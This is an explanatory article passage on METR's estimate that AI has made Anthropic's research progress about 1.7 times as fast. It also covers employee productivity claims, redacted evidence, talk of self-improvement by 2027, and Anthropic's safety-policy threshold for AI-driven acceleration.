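METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed improvement 1.9 times as fast, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae's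 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

Taken literally, the figures imply that the pace would have risen from 1 to 1.2 without AI's help and reached 2 with it, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a far higher estimate, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and had already criticised a similar staff survey in May (METR (2026)).

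The employees could be right about their own tasks without contradicting METR. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a* / *k*)

Speeding up 44% of the work to 12 times its current pace (*k* = 12) would be enough to make the whole lab 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did that 44% instantly, the lab would be only 1.8 times as fast. Further acceleration depends on agents taking over more of the remaining work, such as choosing what to study, which they did worst at in the tests above.

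METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers work that is easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The estimate could be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

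Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That worry is reasonable, but he acknowledged that the secrecy also protects a commercial advantage. METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

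METR's team hadn't expected such a large effect before the report came out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That would require agents to acquire research judgement soon, and they won't necessarily get it by doing familiar work faster. The evidence still better fits what Hassabis in May called "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive but the systems don't yet improve on their own.

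Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, and Anthropic has since said it has met the threshold. METR's central figures alone don't establish this, because the total pace had doubled but AI's share of the increase was slightly too small to double the pace by itself.

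Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. Under the policy described earlier, Anthropic can keep training if a careless competitor is close behind.
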